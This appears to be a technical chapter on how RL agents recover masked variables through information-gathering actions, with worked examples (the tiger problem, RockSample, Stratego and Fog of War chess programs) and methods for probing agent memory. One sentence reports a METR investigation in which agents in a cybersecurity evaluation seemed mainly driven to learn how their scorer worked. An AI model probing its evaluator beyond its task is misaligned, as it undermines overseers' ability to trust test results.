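Recorded episodes show what the history reveals under actions someone else chose, but an agent that chooses its own actions can produce histories unlike any in the recordings. Suppose the cart runs on a 10 m rail with a buffer at each end, and its position is masked so that the agent observes only its velocity. Away from the buffers, velocity readings contain no information about where the cart started, as the rank test showed, so a predictor trained on such episodes would find no leak. But an agent can drive the cart slowly in one direction until its velocity drops to zero with the motor still pushing. The cart is then at the buffer, and the agent can track its position from there by adding up velocities.

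Let M be the cart's starting position, which no action can change. The leakage depends on the policy π that chooses the actions:

leakage(π) = H(M) − H_π(M | history).

A test on recorded histories measures how well the masked variable can be recovered under the policy that produced them. The designer needs to know how well it can be recovered under the policy that reveals it most, out of all those the agent might adopt.

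The trip to the buffer is an information-gathering action, one that an agent chooses at least partly for what it will reveal. Whether the trip is worthwhile depends on the time available. At 1 m/s, the cart takes at most about 20 s to reach the buffer and then the mark. In a one-minute episode with an accurate velocity sensor and ten readings per second, that leaves time to earn about 400 points, whereas a cart at a random place on the rail would earn two or three. In a ten-second episode the trip would often take too long, so a designer who tested only short episodes could miss the behaviour.

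### The value of information

The value of information is the increase in expected reward from observing something before making a decision. For an observation Y and a reward R,

VOI = E[maxₐ E(R | a, Y)] − maxₐ E(R | a).

In the first term the agent sees Y before picking its best action, and in the second it has to pick without Y. Free information never has a negative value for an agent with correct probabilities, because the agent could always ignore it. The value is zero if no possible observation would change the agent's choice, even if observing Y would reduce its uncertainty. For example, an agent that only has to stop a cart gains nothing from learning the colour of the walls. Unlike entropy, this measure is in units of reward.

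Because the value V(b) is convex in the belief b, a planner that uses it automatically credits actions for leading to more certain beliefs, so an agent needs no separate curiosity bonus to gather information. QMDP leaves out this credit. Kaelbling and colleagues note that nearly every action both changes the world and provides information. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions also loses time, and one that drives on may learn from a crash that it was in a dead end.

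### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with two closed doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either one, and a reward is behind the other. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time.

If p is the probability that a door is safe, opening it is worth

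10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100.

With no listening, p is 0.5 and opening either door is worth −45. One report raises p for the better door to 0.85, but opening it is still worth −6.5 because of the 15% chance of losing 100 points. Each report multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, so two reports that agree make the odds 32 to 1 and opening is worth about 6.7. After three that agree, it is worth about 9.4. Contradictory reports cancel out, so only the difference between the number of reports for each side matters.

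If the game ends when the agent opens a door and there is no discounting, the best rule is to listen until one side leads by a certain number of observations. The table shows how the rule performs for each lead and the listening penalties for which that lead is best.

| Lead before opening | Chance of opening the safe door | Worth of opening | Average number of listens | Score when listening costs 1 | Best when listening costs |
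|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 | 0 | −45 | More than 38.5 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | 1 | −7.5 | 7.8 to 38.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.75 to 7.8 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 9.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 0.34 to 1.75 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 0.06 to 0.34 |

With a penalty of 1 point per listen, the agent stops listening at a lead of three reports. Waiting for a lead of four would add only 0.5 points to the expected reward for opening a door and take about 1.5 more listens. Raising the penalty to 10 reduces the best lead to one, so the agent opens the wrong door 15% of the time instead of 0.5%. The agent opens a door without listening only when the penalty exceeds 38.5 points, the expected gain from a single report.

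That limit is so high because the agent has to open a door eventually. If it could leave with 0 points, a single report would be worth nothing, since opening a door after it would be worth −6.5, which is worse than leaving. Two reports agree 74.5% of the time, and opening is then worth 6.7, so together they are worth about 5.0. An agent that can leave therefore listens only if the penalty per report is below about 2.5. A planner that looked only one report ahead would never listen, however small the penalty.

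The penalty for gaining information also has to reflect how often the agent can use it. If the tiger stayed behind the same door for 100 rounds, knowing which door was safe would be worth up to 1,000 points. A penalty of 3 points would then no longer deter the agent that can walk away.

In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues solved, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and the game continues, with later rewards discounted. The best rule is to open a door once the reports favor one side by two, because more listening delays the next reward. Even without discounting, a lead of two earns about 1.08 points per step, compared with 0.98 for a lead of three. When they lowered the accuracy of each report from 85% to 65%, the best lead rose to five, which takes about 15 listens on average. The agent then opens the safe door 96% of the time, compared with 97% before. Adding noise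 to a revealing sensor may therefore slow an agent down while barely reducing the accuracy of its final choice.

The game also shows how misleading recordings can be. Suppose the recorded agent picks at random between listening and the two doors until it opens one. The best possible predictor, using everything that agent heard before opening a door, would locate the tiger 62% of the time. With the same sensor, an agent that listens until one door has three more reports than the other locates the tiger 99.5% of the time.

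### Looking far enough ahead

*Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2012) describes a larger problem called RockSample. A rover knows where the rocks on a map are but not which ones are good. Sampling a good rock earns 10 points, sampling a bad one loses 10, and leaving the map earns 10. The rover can check any rock from a distance. A check doesn't lose any points, but it takes a time step, which reduces the value of all later rewards by 5% when the discount factor is 0.95.

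*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) gives the probability that the sensor is right as (1 + η)/2, where η = 2^(−d/d₀), d is the distance to the rock and d₀ is a constant. The sensor is always right at the rock, right 75% of the time at distance d₀, and right 62.5% of the time at 2d₀. If a rock is equally likely to be good or bad, sampling it blindly has an expected reward of 0, and checking it once first raises this to 5η. The check therefore adds 5 points at the rock but only 1.25 at 2d₀, before counting time. Driving closer is also an information-gathering action, although it looks like ordinary movement.

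In a variant from *Efficient Planning under Uncertainty with Macro-actions* (2014), the rover learns about the rocks by visiting beacons located away from them, which give no reward. A standard planner, SARSOP, sent the rover only to the rocks because it could not search far enough ahead to find the value of visiting the beacons. A planner that treated whole sequences of moves as single steps sent the rover to the beacons and then straight to the good rocks.

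The sensors and the rules were the same for both planners, so a mask that holds against an agent with a short planning horizon may fail against one that plans further ahead. *POMDPs for Autonomous Science Exploration* (2026) reports a smaller effect in another version, where the agent also loses points for moving. Its planner groups sensor readings that mean the same thing, which lets it search deeper in the same computing time. This increased reward by up to 18.6% on maps of 15 × 15 cells. Some of the gain came from better routes, so it does not measure information gathering alone.

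### Why agents have trouble learning to look

A learning agent loses reward as soon as it gathers information and benefits only later, if it has already learned to use what it finds. In the tiger game, an agent that listens twice and then opens a door at random scores −47 on average, compared with −45 if it doesn't listen. Training therefore discourages listening until the agent has learned to act on the reports, which it cannot learn without listening. An agent that can also walk away scores 0 by leaving at once and −7.5 by following a single report, so it has to get through a worse strategy before it discovers that it can score 4 by waiting until one side leads by two reports.

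*Tactile MNIST* (Schneider, Duret and colleagues, 2025) tested how well current methods overcome this. In one of its simulated tasks, an agent has to identify a three-dimensional digit by touch alone, using a small sensor 16 times. The agent predicts the digit after every touch, and training penalises each error. This is far more guidance than the tiger game provides, yet all the methods needed millions of interactions to learn a workable way of exploring.

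When agents had to count between one and three stars among other shapes, learned exploration was no better than touching at random, and accuracy was around 35%, close to guessing. In the wrench-finding task, the best method was still off by 3.4 cm and 63 degrees on average. Exploration learned in simulation did carry over to real touch data in the digit task, where the agent reached 66% accuracy, compared with 78% in simulation. A designer who sees an agent trained from scratch ignore a revealing action therefore learns little about what a better-trained agent would do.

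### Training with extra sensors

Giving part of the training system access to the hidden state makes such behaviour much easier to learn. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, used this for robots that had to find things with a limited view. Their critic receives extra sensor data such as the object's true position. The policy never does, so the robot can work without those sensors after training. The policy learns by maximising

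E[exp(A(s, z, a)/β) ln π(a | z)],

where s is the state, z is the agent's memory and β is a constant. A is the advantage, the critic's estimate of how much better action a is than the agent's usual behaviour. The policy thus imitates past actions, giving more weight to the ones that turned out well.

The critic receives both s and z, so it can account for where the toy is and what the robot has seen so far. It can therefore credit a camera movement that is about to bring the toy into view. A critic that receives only z must average over all the places where the toy might be.

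Hu and colleagues compared this with distillation, the teacher-and-student training that Lee and colleagues used for their blind walking robot. On a simulated task where the robot had to find an object with a wrist camera, distillation stalled at 80% success and their own method reached 100%. The teacher never had to look for the object, so it went straight there. Its student learned to approach the middle of the workspace, which fails when the object is in a corner outside the camera's view. Lee's robot could learn from such a teacher, probably because a walking robot senses the ground with every step, whether or not it is trying to.

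In another task, a real robot had to pick up an object using only its own joint positions and the object's starting position. It succeeded 89% of the time when trained with the extra sensors, 55% when trained by the same method without them, and 41% when trained only to imitate demonstrations. In four further tasks, a robot arm used its wrist camera to search shelves and cabinets for a toy, and then π₀, a general-purpose robot model without memory, took over to grasp it. The table gives a search score out of 100 for getting the toy into view, approaching it and staying on it. The average number of steps is in brackets.

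| Controller | Pineapple on a bookshelf | Duck on a bookshelf | Bookshelf and cabinet | Two shelves and cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sensors in training | 92 (37) | 81 (27) | 78 (46) | 73 (43) |
| Same method, no extra sensors | 80 (34) | 63 (30) | 52 (38) | 33 (67) |
| Imitation of demonstrations | 30 (84) | 48 (23) | 28 (125) | 32 (77) |
| π₀ alone | 11 (263) | 67 (230) | 10 (280) | 30 (253) |
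| Programmed search of every hiding place | 64 (105) | 96 (107) | 53 (183) | 78 (297) |

The programmed search scored highest on two of the tasks but took three to seven times as many steps as the best learned controller. Extra sensors also helped on a simulated task where the object was always visible, so part of their benefit comes from making learning easier in general. Still, contrary to a common assumption about masks, developers can use a variable to teach the agent how to look for it, even if that variable will be hidden once the agent is in use.

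### Changing only what the robot can do

*ActiveArena* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how much the revealing actions contribute, using 35 simulated tasks built for a two-armed robot that can turn its head and torso. The workspace extends halfway around the robot, so no single view covers it, and some tasks also require opening containers or turning objects over. The table shows the results of removing either the robot's memory or only the actions that move its viewpoint.

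| Robot | Success in familiar scenes | Success in new, more cluttered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and movable viewpoint | 63.0% | 47.6% |
| Movable viewpoint, no memory | 27.4% | 6.1% |
| Memory, fixed viewpoint | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The fixed robot succeeded in only 6 of 1,750 attempts in familiar scenes, even though it kept its memory and arms. In 96% of its failures, it never saw all the relevant objects. The success rate was this low partly because the researchers chose tasks that a robot cannot solve from its first view. Still, the result shows that removing actions can work where limiting memory would not be enough.

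The complete robot's 63% success rate is a poor way to judge a mask, because it greatly understates how much the robot found out. Only 2.3% of its failures in familiar scenes, or less than 1% of all attempts, came from not finding the relevant objects. In most of the other failures, the robot had everything relevant in view at the end and still made a mistake.

Changing how a robot moves can have a similar effect without adding or removing any action. *Effect of Gait Design on Proprioceptive Sensing of Terrain Properties* (Fulcher, Caporale and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of walking on sand with the same four-legged robot and joint sensors. In a slow crawl, the robot stood on three legs and pressed the fourth into the ground at 8 cm/s, with each push lasting 1,250 milliseconds. In a trot, its feet hit the sand at more than 50 cm/s, and each push lasted 10 to 80 milliseconds.

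The crawl gave close estimates of the strength of loose, medium and packed sand. The trot distinguished loose from packed sand but overestimated the strength of all three. The gaits differed more when the researchers laid brittle plaster tiles on the sand and tried to detect breaks from the sudden drop in force. The crawling robot detected 7 of 11 breaks and raised 3 false alarms in 73 other steps. The trotting robot detected every break but raised false alarms on 56 of 64 other steps.

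A designer who had only recordings of the trot might conclude that a robot without cameras can't tell when it breaks through a crust. A better detector might extract more information from the same recordings, since Fulcher and colleagues used one fixed threshold for both gaits. Getting the information by crawling also takes time, because one full cycle of the crawl lasts 20 s, compared with about half a second for the trot. A robot rewarded for speed has a reason not to crawl unless knowing about the crust is worth the delay.

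### Testing with an agent that can act

A designer can look for the largest leak by training an agent rewarded only for naming the masked variable correctly. This agent needs the same observations and actions as the agent the mask is meant to stop, and episodes at least as long. Its critic can receive the variable during training. The designer then collects new episodes from this agent and trains a separate predictor on them, as in the search for leaks in recorded data. The results on touch show that such an agent may never learn to explore well, so programmed searches are worth adding, such as driving the cart to each buffer or opening every drawer.

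The designer should also train an agent on the actual task, because an agent that could find out the variable may have no reason to. To measure how much the information is worth to this agent, the designer can subtract a penalty from its reward for each revealing action and gradually raise that penalty. At each level, the designer retrains the agent, counts how often it takes the action and measures again how well a predictor can recover the variable. The total penalty an agent would accept cannot exceed the difference between its best score when it is given the variable without penalty and its best score without any information about it. For the agent that must open one of the tiger's doors, that difference is 55 points. The penalty only deters an agent that is trying to maximise that reward.

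An agent may try to learn things outside its task. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated an incident for the evaluator METR and found that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly motivated by learning how its scorer worked.

Removing a revealing action does not depend on the agent's goals, but the agent may find a substitute. If the designer blocks off the left-hand end of the cart's rail, the agent can use the right-hand buffer. The designer therefore has to retrain the agent after each removal and measure the leakage again. Sometimes the substitute is an action that the task requires. Suppose the tiger stays behind the same door for 100 rounds and the agent cannot listen. Opening a door at random in the first round loses 45 points on average but shows where the tiger is, so the agent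 can earn 10 points in each of the other 99 rounds.

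## Estimating what an opponent is hiding

In a card game or a negotiation, unlike in the tiger problem, an opponent controls part of what the agent observes and wants the masked variable to stay hidden. The agent has to work out what each of the opponent's actions reveals, which depends on how the opponent chooses them.

### Why the belief depends on strategy

In the Bayes filter, known probabilities connect each state with the observations it produces. When an opponent is hiding something, the opponent's strategy determines some of those probabilities. Let σ(a | m) be the probability that an opponent takes action a when the hidden variable has the value m. After seeing a, the observer's belief becomes

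b′(m) = σ(a | m) b(m) / Σₙ σ(a | n) b(n).

How much an action changes the belief about a hidden value depends on what the opponent would have done with other hidden values. If the opponent is equally likely to take the action whatever the hidden value, the belief does not change. Staying put is evidence that a piece is weak only if a strong piece would probably have advanced. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, give this dependence as a reason why hidden information makes the right move so hard to determine.

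The rules still determine which values are possible. In the board game Stratego, Bombs cannot move, so a piece that has moved is not a Bomb, whatever the opponent's strategy. The strategy affects only how likely the remaining possibilities are.

### A small bluffing game

Suppose an opponent has one hidden piece, which is equally likely to be strong or weak, and can advance it or leave it in place. If the piece stays, nobody scores. If it advances, the observer can retreat, which gives the opponent 1 point, or attack. Attacking a strong piece gives the opponent 2 points, and attacking a weak one takes 1 point from them. The game is zero-sum.

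The table shows four strategies for the opponent. The last column assumes that the observer knows the strategy and makes the best reply.

| When the piece advances | Chance that an advancing piece is strong | Bits leaked | Opponent's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong always, weak never | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Strong always, weak half the time | 67% | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Both always | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
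| Both half the time | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

The last two strategies leave the observer's belief unchanged, but neither earns the opponent the most points. The opponent does best by bluffing with half of the weak pieces, which reveals some information. The observer is then equally well off attacking or retreating. If the opponent earned 3 points instead of 2 when the observer attacked a strong piece, the best strategy would be to advance every piece, and the belief would stay at 50%. An opponent who wants to win will therefore hide the variable only as far as doing so improves the score.

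The observer has to randomise too. An observer who always retreats loses 1 point per game on average to an opponent who responds by always bluffing, while one who attacks half the time loses at most 0.75 on average. If the opponent also bluffs half the time, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Programs for these games usually search for an equilibrium because it limits their average losses even against an opponent who knows their strategy.

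A wrong assumption about the opponent's strategy can put the observer at a serious disadvantage. If the observer believes that the opponent never bluffs, it will take every advance as proof of a strong piece. An opponent who always advances then scores 1 point per game instead of 0.5.

### Obscuro and Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, players see their own pieces and the squares those pieces could move to, and they win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, the first program to play the game better than any human. Chance plays no part in the game, so everything hidden comes from the opponent's choices. If a player always made the same move in the same situation, an opponent who knew this strategy could predict every move and would in effect be playing ordinary chess.

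Randomising helps even in an ending with only two kings. A king with two adjacent safe squares can pick one at random and then move back and forth between them. At every step, the other player assigns each square a 50% probability. Zhang and Sandholm show that the other king cannot approach without being captured half the time, so the first player is sure of at least a draw.

At each turn, Obscuro lists every position consistent with its observations so far. The list usually contains no more than a million positions. Over 1,000 games it averaged 17,264, and a list of that length leaves at most about 14 bits of uncertainty. The list can grow from hundreds of positions to millions and shrink back within a few moves.

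Analysing the whole list of possible positions would take too long, so Obscuro keeps the relevant analysis from its previous turn and, if that covers fewer than 256 of them, adds others at random. It then has to predict how the opponent would play, which depends on what the opponent believes. The opponent may consider positions that Obscuro has already ruled out, and may also consider how Obscuro would play in them. Zhang and Sandholm give two positions, each reached after two moves by each side, that are connected by nine levels of such reasoning. Following every such chain could add 10¹⁸ positions. Obscuro therefore drops a position once it can infer that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled it out. This sometimes discards a position that matters, so the method has no worst-case guarantee.

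Obscuro then solves the remaining game approximately. Its solver, a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, repeatedly shifts each player's strategy towards moves that would have scored better against the other player's strategy. Meanwhile, Obscuro extends the promising lines of play and uses the chess program Stockfish to evaluate each new position as if both players could see the whole board. With five seconds per move, it reaches about a million positions and looks almost 11 moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. It then picks one of at most three moves at random, using the probabilities it calculated.

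Obscuro never calculates a probability for every position on its list. The closest thing it has to a belief is the strategy it computed for the opponent on the previous turn. In one of its two ways of setting up the game, this strategy determines half of the weight given to each situation the opponent might be in, and the other half is the same for all situations. This version scored 53.3% over 10,000 games against one that weighted all situations equally, so estimating the opponent's strategy this way helped only slightly.

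### Ataraxos and Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10×10 board and tries to capture the opponent's Flag. The opponent sees their positions but not their types. When a piece moves onto an opposing one, both players see what the two pieces are, and at least one leaves the board. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, or about 110 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely, so a program cannot list them the way Obscuro lists chess positions.

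Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, which learned by playing about 163 million games against itself. One network chooses the starting arrangement and another chooses moves. After training these, they trained a belief network to predict the hidden pieces in further games between copies of the program. It predicts the pieces m₁, …, mₖ one at a time:

P(m₁, …, mₖ | h) = P(m₁ | h) P(m₂ | m₁, h) ⋯ P(mₖ | m₁, …, mₖ₋₁, h),

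where h is the information the player has. Each prediction takes account of the earlier ones. Once the network has guessed that one piece is the Marshal, the highest-ranking piece, it can give the others almost no chance of being the Marshal, because each side has only one.

The network's input includes the last 32 moves and a record of how each piece has behaved, such as whether it has threatened another piece, fled from one or passed up a chance to attack. The meaning of these clues depends on the opponent's strategy. A piece that fled from a Colonel is probably weaker, unless the opponent sometimes bluffs by retreating with strong pieces.

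Before each move, Ataraxos draws about 1,000/n arrangements from the belief network, where n is the number of legal moves. With 20 legal moves, it draws 50. It tries every legal move in each arrangement, plays 39 further moves for both sides and predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The average prediction for a move is q. The program then chooses the move with a probability proportional to

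(e^q ρ^0.002 π^0.02)^(1/0.022),

where π is the move network's original probability for that move and ρ is its probability if the program first picked a movable piece at random and then a legal move for it. Raising a move's q by 0.01 makes it about 1.6 times as likely relative to the others.

Fifty arrangements can be enough because, as in an opinion poll, the error in an average depends mainly on the number of samples and how much their results vary. The number of possible arrangements hardly matters. Trying every move in the same arrangements also makes the comparison between moves fairer.

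The belief network learned what Ataraxos would be hiding, which may differ from what a human opponent is hiding. To help the network handle unfamiliar play, Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of it during training. They also found that the search must not depart too far from the move network's original choices. When they removed π from the formula, the program's Elo rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it reached without search. They attribute the drop to the search fitting too closely to quirks of the program's own play that other opponents do not share.

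### Results against programs and people

The table gives the results of the main matches.

| Program | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscuro | Best earlier program | 834 | 33 | 133 |
| Obscuro | Human players of varying strength | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| Obscuro | Top-ranked human player | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Ataraxos | Pim Niemeijer | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Ataraxos | Visitors to the 2025 world championship | 38 | 0 | 2 |

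Obscuro scored 85.1% against the earlier program, counting draws as half a win. Pim Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships. According to the match archive, AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, he knew that Ataraxos's strategy would not change during the 20 games and could look for weaknesses to exploit. Because the strategy is randomized, knowing that it was fixed did not tell him where the pieces were. Ataraxos surrounds its Flag with Bombs in about two-thirds of its arrangements, so even an opponent who knows this must allow for the other third.

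Neither paper reports how often the program's beliefs about these games were correct. For Stratego, the closest evidence is the benefit of search, which uses arrangements drawn from the belief network. Search raised Ataraxos's rating from 2,095 to 2,218, a difference that normally corresponds to a score of about 67%. This comparison does not show how much of the gain came from accurate beliefs and how much from looking ahead.

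A program may also play well without a separate belief. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, which uses neither search nor explicit estimates of the hidden pieces. It won 42 of 50 ranked games on an online platform, though Sokota and colleagues point out that its opponents were far from the best and did not know they were playing a program. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information, using a reward based only on whether it won or lost. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An agent may therefore be able to deal with a mask even if it has no component for estimating the masked variable.

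### Bluffing and scouting

DeepNash's games show how a player can protect hidden information. In one position, it could have captured a piece of rank 6 with its 9, but it assigned that move zero probability. Perolat and colleagues suggest that keeping the 9's identity secret was worth more than the capture. In another, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8, but the opponent had revealed most of their strongest pieces and DeepNash had revealed none. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and won.

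DeepNash also made weak pieces look strong. In one game it chased an 8 with a Scout (rank 2) as if the Scout were the Marshal (rank 10). The opponent attacked the Scout with their Spy, the only piece that can attack the Marshal and survive, and lost the Spy. In another game, the opponent thought DeepNash's real Marshal was a bluff and lost an 8 attacking it. The second bluff works only because weak pieces sometimes advance, as in the first game. An opponent who never expected this would have no reason to attack.

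Obscuro bluffed by capturing with a bishop on a square its opponent was defending. Obscuro's queen was not protecting the bishop, but the opponent could not see that, so recapturing would have risked the opponent's own queen.

Scouting means moving partly to learn what the opponent has. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* notes that each battle in Stratego gives information as well as a possible material gain. Scouts are useful for this because they can cross any number of empty squares in a straight line, and losing one matters little. DeepNash usually places some Scouts at the front and others further back so it can scout both early and late. Human players observed that Ataraxos keeps its Scouts longer than people do.

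A battle also reveals the attacker, which is why DeepNash passed up the capture with its 9. Seeking information can therefore also give the opponent information, unlike listening for the tiger. In Fog of War chess, the number of possibilities for the hidden part of the position could grow to at least two billion, but Zhang and Sandholm say this almost never happens because both players work to obtain information. Neither they nor Sokota and colleagues measure how much scouting improves their programs' scores.

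### Comparing with a player who sees everything

These programs beat people whose view was masked in the same way. The results show that the programs are better at playing with hidden information, but not how much that information would have been worth. The right test is a match between a program that sees only what the rules allow and an equally capable one that sees every piece, but neither Zhang and Sandholm nor Sokota and colleagues report one.

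Fog of War chess provides some indirect evidence that the mask matters even at the highest level. Zhang and Sandholm report that most of Obscuro's games against the top-ranked player were decided when one side lost material because it did not know where the opponent's pieces were. They argue that strong players have to take such risks. In one game, Obscuro was losing and sent its queen on a long route around the board to attack the opposing king. The attack succeeded, but the opponent could easily have stopped it if they had seen it coming.

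Obscuro also played 10,000 games against itself, and ten of them ended within six moves by each side because one player had not guarded against an attack by the queen. Zhang and Sandholm believe that most or all of these games were consistent with the best play, since guarding against every possible threat has its own disadvantages. If the whole board were visible, a program this strong would have no reason to leave its king open to capture.

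Doubling Obscuro's time per move helped less when it already had more time. With an eighth of a second per move, it scored 56.4% against a copy of itself that had half as long. With 16 seconds against 8, it scored only 52.3%. Programs for ordinary chess, where both players see the whole board, also show diminishing returns, so this pattern is not evidence that hidden information was the limit.

In the small bluffing game, an observer who can see the piece will retreat from a strong one and attack a weak one. The opponent's score then falls from 0.75 to 0.5 if they know this and advance only strong pieces, or to 0.25 if they don't know and keep bluffing with half of the weak pieces. The mask therefore lowers the observer's score by 0.25 or 0.5 points, depending on whether the opponent adapts to its removal. A designer who runs this comparison on a larger game should report whether the opponent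 adapts.

The opponent's strategy also affects tests for leakage. A predictor trained on games against an opponent who never bluffs may learn to infer a strong piece from every advance, but this leak shrinks or disappears once the opponent starts bluffing. If the recorded opponents hide the variable well, the test may miss what a careless opponent would reveal. The designer should test with several opponents, including one trained to keep the variable hidden, and train a new predictor for each.

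## Measuring what an agent has recovered

Obscuro and Ataraxos beat strong players, but those wins do not measure how accurate the agents' beliefs about the hidden pieces were. A designer with access to a trained agent's internal activity can check whether that activity encodes the masked variable, and then whether changing the encoded value changes what the agent does.

### Reading the variable, then changing it

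Suppose an agent on the ring of four cells has to reach the object's next cell first, and the object's direction is masked. The designer runs the trained agent through many new episodes and records its memory h and the object's true direction at each step. The designer then trains a probe to predict the direction from h. The probe is usually linear, so it predicts the direction from the sign of w · h + c, and training changes only w and c.

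Suppose the probe is right 98% of the time. To check whether that accuracy depends on memory, the designer should train a second probe on the current observation alone. On the ring, the second probe would score 50%, so the first probe's success must come from memory. On the cart with a microphone, the second probe might score as well as the first, in which case the first probe's accuracy would not be evidence of memory.

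A third probe uses the memory of an untrained copy of the agent, which has random weights and receives the same episodes. As with the frozen networks, a random memory can retain much about recent observations. If this probe also scores 98%, the history contains the direction and the mask has failed, but this would not be evidence that training taught the agent to recover the direction.

To test whether the agent uses the stored direction, the designer adds a multiple of w to h, large enough to change the probe's output from "clockwise" to "anticlockwise", and lets the agent act. If the agent then heads for the opposite cell, its action probably depends on the stored direction. The designer also adds random vectors of the same length to measure how often an arbitrary change to h has the same effect.

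Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied most of this procedure to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The whole Sokoban board is visible, so they probed for the agent's plans, such as the direction from which it would next step onto a given square. Probes with only 160 weights predicted these plans far better from the agent's memory than from the observation. They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the memory to make the agent choose the long one. The table shows how often this worked.

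| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe's vector | Agent's route, random vector | Box's route, probe's vector | Box's route, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Random vectors often worked too, and their success rates varied widely between vectors. The 56% in the first layer is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if random edits never succeeded.

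### A collision sensor that nobody installed

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) tested whether agents' memory contained information about collisions, which the agents had no sensor to detect. The agents had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar simulated house, and received only the goal's position and their own position and heading. A linear probe on their memory detected collisions with 98% accuracy, and ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. Collisions are easy to infer, because an agent that tries to move forward 25 cm and doesn't has probably hit something.

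The layout of the house is harder to infer. To test whether an agent's memory contained the layout, Wijmans and colleagues gave its final memory to a second agent, which then attempted the same trip. On a scale where 100% means always arriving by the shortest path, the first agent scored 62.9% and the second 85.0%. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network, scored about 72%. So about nine of the 22 points gained came from something other than the contents of the memory.

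The second agent had also been trained to read the memory it received. Its success shows that the memory contained useful information about the house, but not that the first agent used it. Limiting how far back the first agent's memory reached gives better evidence that the agent used it. With no memory, the first agent almost never reached its destination, and its performance improved as its memory was extended to about a thousand steps.

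Wijmans and colleagues also decoded a rough floor plan from the blind agents' memory, but found no conclusive evidence of one in agents with a depth camera. They suggest that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution. If so, masking part of an agent's observations can lead it to store more about its surroundings.

### Mutual information between memory and belief

*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) measures how much of the whole belief an agent has recovered, which a probe for one variable does not show. It uses the mutual information I(h; b) between the agent's recurrent memory h and the correct belief b, and tracks it through training for five kinds of recurrent network, with four runs of each.

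One environment is a T-shaped maze that works like the corridor with a coloured light. The maze is 50 or 100 steps long, and the treasure is up or down from the crossroads at the far end. In another version, the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time. In Mountain Hike, the agent has to reach a summit using only noisy readings of its altitude, and in the harder version it is not told which way it is facing. Lambrechts and colleagues calculated the belief exactly in the mazes and approximated it with a particle filter on the mountain.

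Their estimator, called MINE, trains a separate network T that takes a memory and a belief and outputs a number. It relies on the inequality

I(h; b) ≥ E_matched[T(h, b)] − ln E_shuffled[exp T(h, b)].

Matched pairs come from the same moment, and shuffled pairs combine a memory from one moment with a belief from another. Suppose the state is a fair coin that the agent has seen and remembers. The best T outputs ln 2 when memory and belief agree, and a very large negative number when they disagree. Matched pairs always agree, so the first term is ln 2. Half the shuffled pairs agree, so the average of exp T is ½ × 2 = 1, whose logarithm is 0. The bound is therefore ln 2 nats, or 1 bit, which equals the true mutual information. A badly trained T gives a lower figure, so a low estimate may be due to T rather than to the agent's memory.

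Information and return both rose during training. Their correlation was 0.82 in the 50-step maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other environments. No agent in the 50-step maze earned the maximum return with less than 5 bits of information, and the best agents reached about 6.5 of a possible 6.7 bits. These results do not prove that the information caused the higher return, since training could improve both.

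The total also may not show which information the agent lacks. The maze has 51 positions and two possible places for the treasure, so 5.7 of the 6.7 bits concern position and only 1 concerns the treasure. An agent that knew only its position would pass the 5-bit mark and still have to guess at the crossroads. A designer who has masked one variable should therefore measure the information about that variable separately.

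Lambrechts and colleagues similarly separated relevant from irrelevant variables. They added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the task, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. During training, the agent's memory came to hold more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones, and both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. But with four irrelevant variables in the maze, the memory still held more bits about them than about the relevant ones, because they varied so much. A designer therefore cannot assume that an agent will discard a masked variable just because the task does not require it.

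### Beliefs inside transformers

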